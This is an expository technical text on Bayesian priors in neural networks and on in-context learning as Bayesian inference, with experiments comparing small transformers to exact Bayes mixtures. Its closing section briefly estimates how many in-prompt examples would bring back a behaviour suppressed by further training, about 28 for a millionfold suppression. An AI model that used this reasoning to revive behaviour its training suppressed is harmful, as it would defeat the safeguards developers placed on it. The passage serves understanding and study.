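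A greedy variant trains one neuron at a time on the errors left by the previous neurons. McDonald shows that this improves the squared-error rate from the fourth root to the cube root. McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors*, study how to sample the greedy posterior. When its gain is 1/√n and the errors and the curvature of ψ are at most 1, their proof for the uniform prior requires more than 20n inputs, or 200,000 for 10,000 observations. They conjecture that √n inputs, or 100 in this example, would be enough.

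Most Bayesian neural networks use a different prior, in which every weight is normal with a fixed scale. In *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Coulson and Wells (2026) test deep ReLU networks with such priors on a simple problem. The learner observes p unknown means, each with normal noise of variance 1, and its prior on the means is the distribution of the network's outputs at a fixed input. For a network with L layers, the tail of this prior falls roughly like exp(−c‖θ‖^(2/L)), where θ is the list of means and c is a constant. The penalty for a large θ therefore grows like ‖θ‖^(2/L), whereas it would grow only like ln ‖θ‖ if the tail fell like a power of ‖θ‖.

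Coulson and Wells prove that the posterior mean has a larger worst-case squared error than the raw observations used as estimates. Adding a prior on the network's output scale removes this defect when p is at least 5. It also gives the lowest worst-case KL risk for predicting new data.

### Learning a prior from many tasks

Networks that forecast sequences can acquire a prior through training. Suppose training draws a task τ with probability π(τ), then a sequence x from that task's distribution p_τ. Overall, the training sequences follow the mixture m(x) = Σ π(τ) p_τ(x). A predictor M that gives each whole sequence the probability M(x) has an expected log loss of

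E[−ln M(x)] = H(m) + D(m‖M)

Here H(m) is the entropy of the training sequences, which no predictor can reduce. The ideal predictor is the Bayes mixture, M = m, as in the earlier case of a truth drawn from the prior, except that the prior is now the training distribution of tasks.

After training, the network's weights stay fixed, but its forecasts still adapt to the examples in the sequence. Researchers call this in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as "amortized" inference, because the network learns the inference rule once, during training, and reuses it on every new sequence.

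The earlier bound on a mixture's regret against a single model then gives, for every sequence,

ln(p_τ(x)/M(x)) ≤ ln(1/π(τ)) + ln(m(x)/M(x))

The first term on the right bounds the ideal predictor's regret. For a continuum of tasks, the prior-mass bound replaces it. The second term is the extra regret from imperfect training, and its average over all training sequences is D(m‖M).

A network can have a small average error and still make large errors on rare tasks. With δ = D(m‖M), the expected training error on task τ can be as large as (δ + √(δ/2))/π(τ), because the task supplies only a fraction π(τ) of the sequences. The ideal predictor's regret on the task is at most ln(1/π(τ)), which grows much more slowly as the task becomes rarer. For a task that makes up one training sequence in a thousand, this bound is 6.9 nats. A network with δ = 0.01 could match the ideal predictor on nearly all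 other sequences and still lose an extra 10 nats per sequence on this task.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove a similar decomposition for squared loss. The error equals the posterior variance, which no predictor can avoid, plus a "Bayes gap" between the network and the ideal predictor. They bound the gap for a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that gives all examples equal attention. With P training prompts of n examples each and J learned features, the gap is at most of order

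J/(nP) + 1/P

up to logarithms, plus an approximation error that falls as J grows. Longer prompts shrink only the first term, so they cannot make up for too few tasks. When training mixes several types of task, the posterior weight of the wrong types falls exponentially with the number of examples. If the inputs at test time differ from those in training, the bound on the gap grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions.

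### Trained transformers against exact Bayes

Researchers can check these claims on synthetic tasks with a known prior. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on sequences with freshly drawn parameters and compared their forecasts with those of the exact Bayes mixture. Their results are in bits, converted to nats below.

In the simplest experiment, the sequences were coin tosses. One transformer trained on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with a uniformly random bias. On test coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first transformer's total loss over 256 tosses was 1.589 nats lower than the second's. The difference between the exact Bayesian mixtures for the two priors was 1.587 nats. By the Clarke–Barron law, the uniform prior has a regret of about 2.27 nats on these coins. The two-point prior has a regret of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which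 gives a difference of 1.58.

Harder sources had hidden structure. In one, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of integers from 1 to 8, and each half of the pair followed its own Markov chain. A learner that knows this structure has 112 free probabilities to estimate instead of 4,032. When the mapping from symbols to pairs was the same in every sequence, two-layer transformers stayed within 0.086 nats per symbol of the exact mixture, and four-layer transformers within 0.034.

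The transformers did worse when the code changed from sequence to sequence and they had to infer it from the context. In this version, each of the 16 symbols stood for one of 2 × 8 pairs. The table gives the expected divergence of the next forecast from the truth after 1,024 symbols, with two training runs for each transformer.

| Predictor | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Exact mixture | 0.026 |
| Eight-layer transformer, longer training | 0.028, 0.028 |
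| Exact mixture that ignores the pairs | 0.086 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.099, 0.093 |

The two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian learner that treats the 16 symbols as unrelated. With eight layers and four times as many training sequences, the networks nearly matched the mixture that takes the pairs into account. The two chains have d = 58 free probabilities, so the d/(2n) rule gives 0.028 nats for the next forecast, close to the exact mixture's value. In this test, the gap came from too little capacity or training, and the networks were approaching the Bayes mixture.

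Feder and Urbanke also tested the transformers on sequences unlike those in training. In one test they scrambled the 64 symbols, so that the pairs no longer followed two independent chains. No model in the training family then matches the source, and the exact mixture's regret per symbol should approach a floor, the D* defined in the section on misspecification. For the harder of two settings, they calculated a floor of 1.55 nats. After 1,024 symbols, the exact mixture's regret was 1.594 nats and the transformer's was 1.600.

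In another test, the source changed after 256 symbols. The Bayes mixture's calculated extra regret at the 1,024th symbol was 0.239 nats per symbol when both chains were replaced, twice the amount for replacing one. The transformer's extra regret was 0.243. Its failures on unfamiliar data were therefore predictable from its training prior, which is stronger evidence for the Bayesian account than a good fit on familiar data.

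Capacity also mattered in other experiments. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes earlier work in which large transformers matched the Bayes-optimal forecasts for mixtures of Gaussian tasks. The researchers suspected that small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by something like gradient descent. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes how Reuter and colleagues trained transformers to produce samples from the posterior over hidden parameters, then compared these with samples from slow, accurate methods. The two sets of samples were often close, including on some data that differed from the training data.

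Some practitioners choose the training tasks so that the network imitates a Bayesian learner with a particular prior. One of these prior-data fitted networks, TabPFN, forecasts very well on small tables of data. Coulson and Wells point out that such a network has the defects of its prior. If the prior's tails are too light, better training only brings the forecasts closer to those of a Bayesian learner with that flaw.

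### What transfers to large language models

Large language models are pretrained with log loss on text, so the argument about the ideal predictor applies to pretraining, with the distribution of the training text in place of the synthetic one. This distribution can be split into "tasks" in many ways, and the regret bound holds for each split. If one in a billion documents is of a certain kind, an ideal predictor's total regret on such a document is at most about 20.7 nats relative to a predictor that knew the kind from the start.

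Nobody can compute that bound for a real model, because the prior weight of a task such as translating legal contracts is unknown. Nobody can check how close the model comes to the bound either, because developers observe only the total loss, H(m) + D(m‖M), and the entropy of text is unknown. Feder and Urbanke could measure the gap because they had written the sources themselves. The gap matters most for rare tasks, where the error can be large even when the average training error is small.

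Even a perfect predictor of text may perform a task badly, because it forecasts what the text is likely to contain. If most examples of the task in the training data contain mistakes, it would forecast mistakes until the prompt gave enough evidence of a more careful author. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that, under conditions that include positive prior weight on the true task, the ideal predictor's posterior concentrates on that task as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on the training distribution. When the task lies outside the mixture, extra examples move the predictor only towards the closest component, as with the scrambled symbols, so they help only if that component resembles the task.

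Developers usually train a model further on instructions, human ratings or rewards, and the resulting model need not minimise log loss on any known mixture of tasks. The Bayesian picture may still be a useful approximation. Wakayama and Suzuki cite Arora and colleagues (2025), whose Bayesian scaling laws predict that behaviours suppressed by training can return when a prompt contains many examples of them. The logarithm in the regret bound may explain why. If the extra training divides a behaviour's prior weight by a million, bringing it back takes only 13.8 more nats of evidence, or 28 more examples at half a nat each. Real prompts may not supply evidence at a constant rate, and the calculation assumes that the extra training changed only the prior weights.

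Users can gain control over the unknown prior by putting information about it in the prompt. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) trains a transformer on tasks from many different priors. Each training prompt contains several data sets from tasks that share a prior, followed by the data for the target task. The network can then infer which prior applies before it forecasts, much as the lifelong learner builds its prior from earlier tasks. A user can change the prior by supplying different data sets, without retraining the network. The guarantee then depends on how much weight training gave to priors like the user's. For an ideal predictor, the added regret is again logarithmic in the inverse of that weight.
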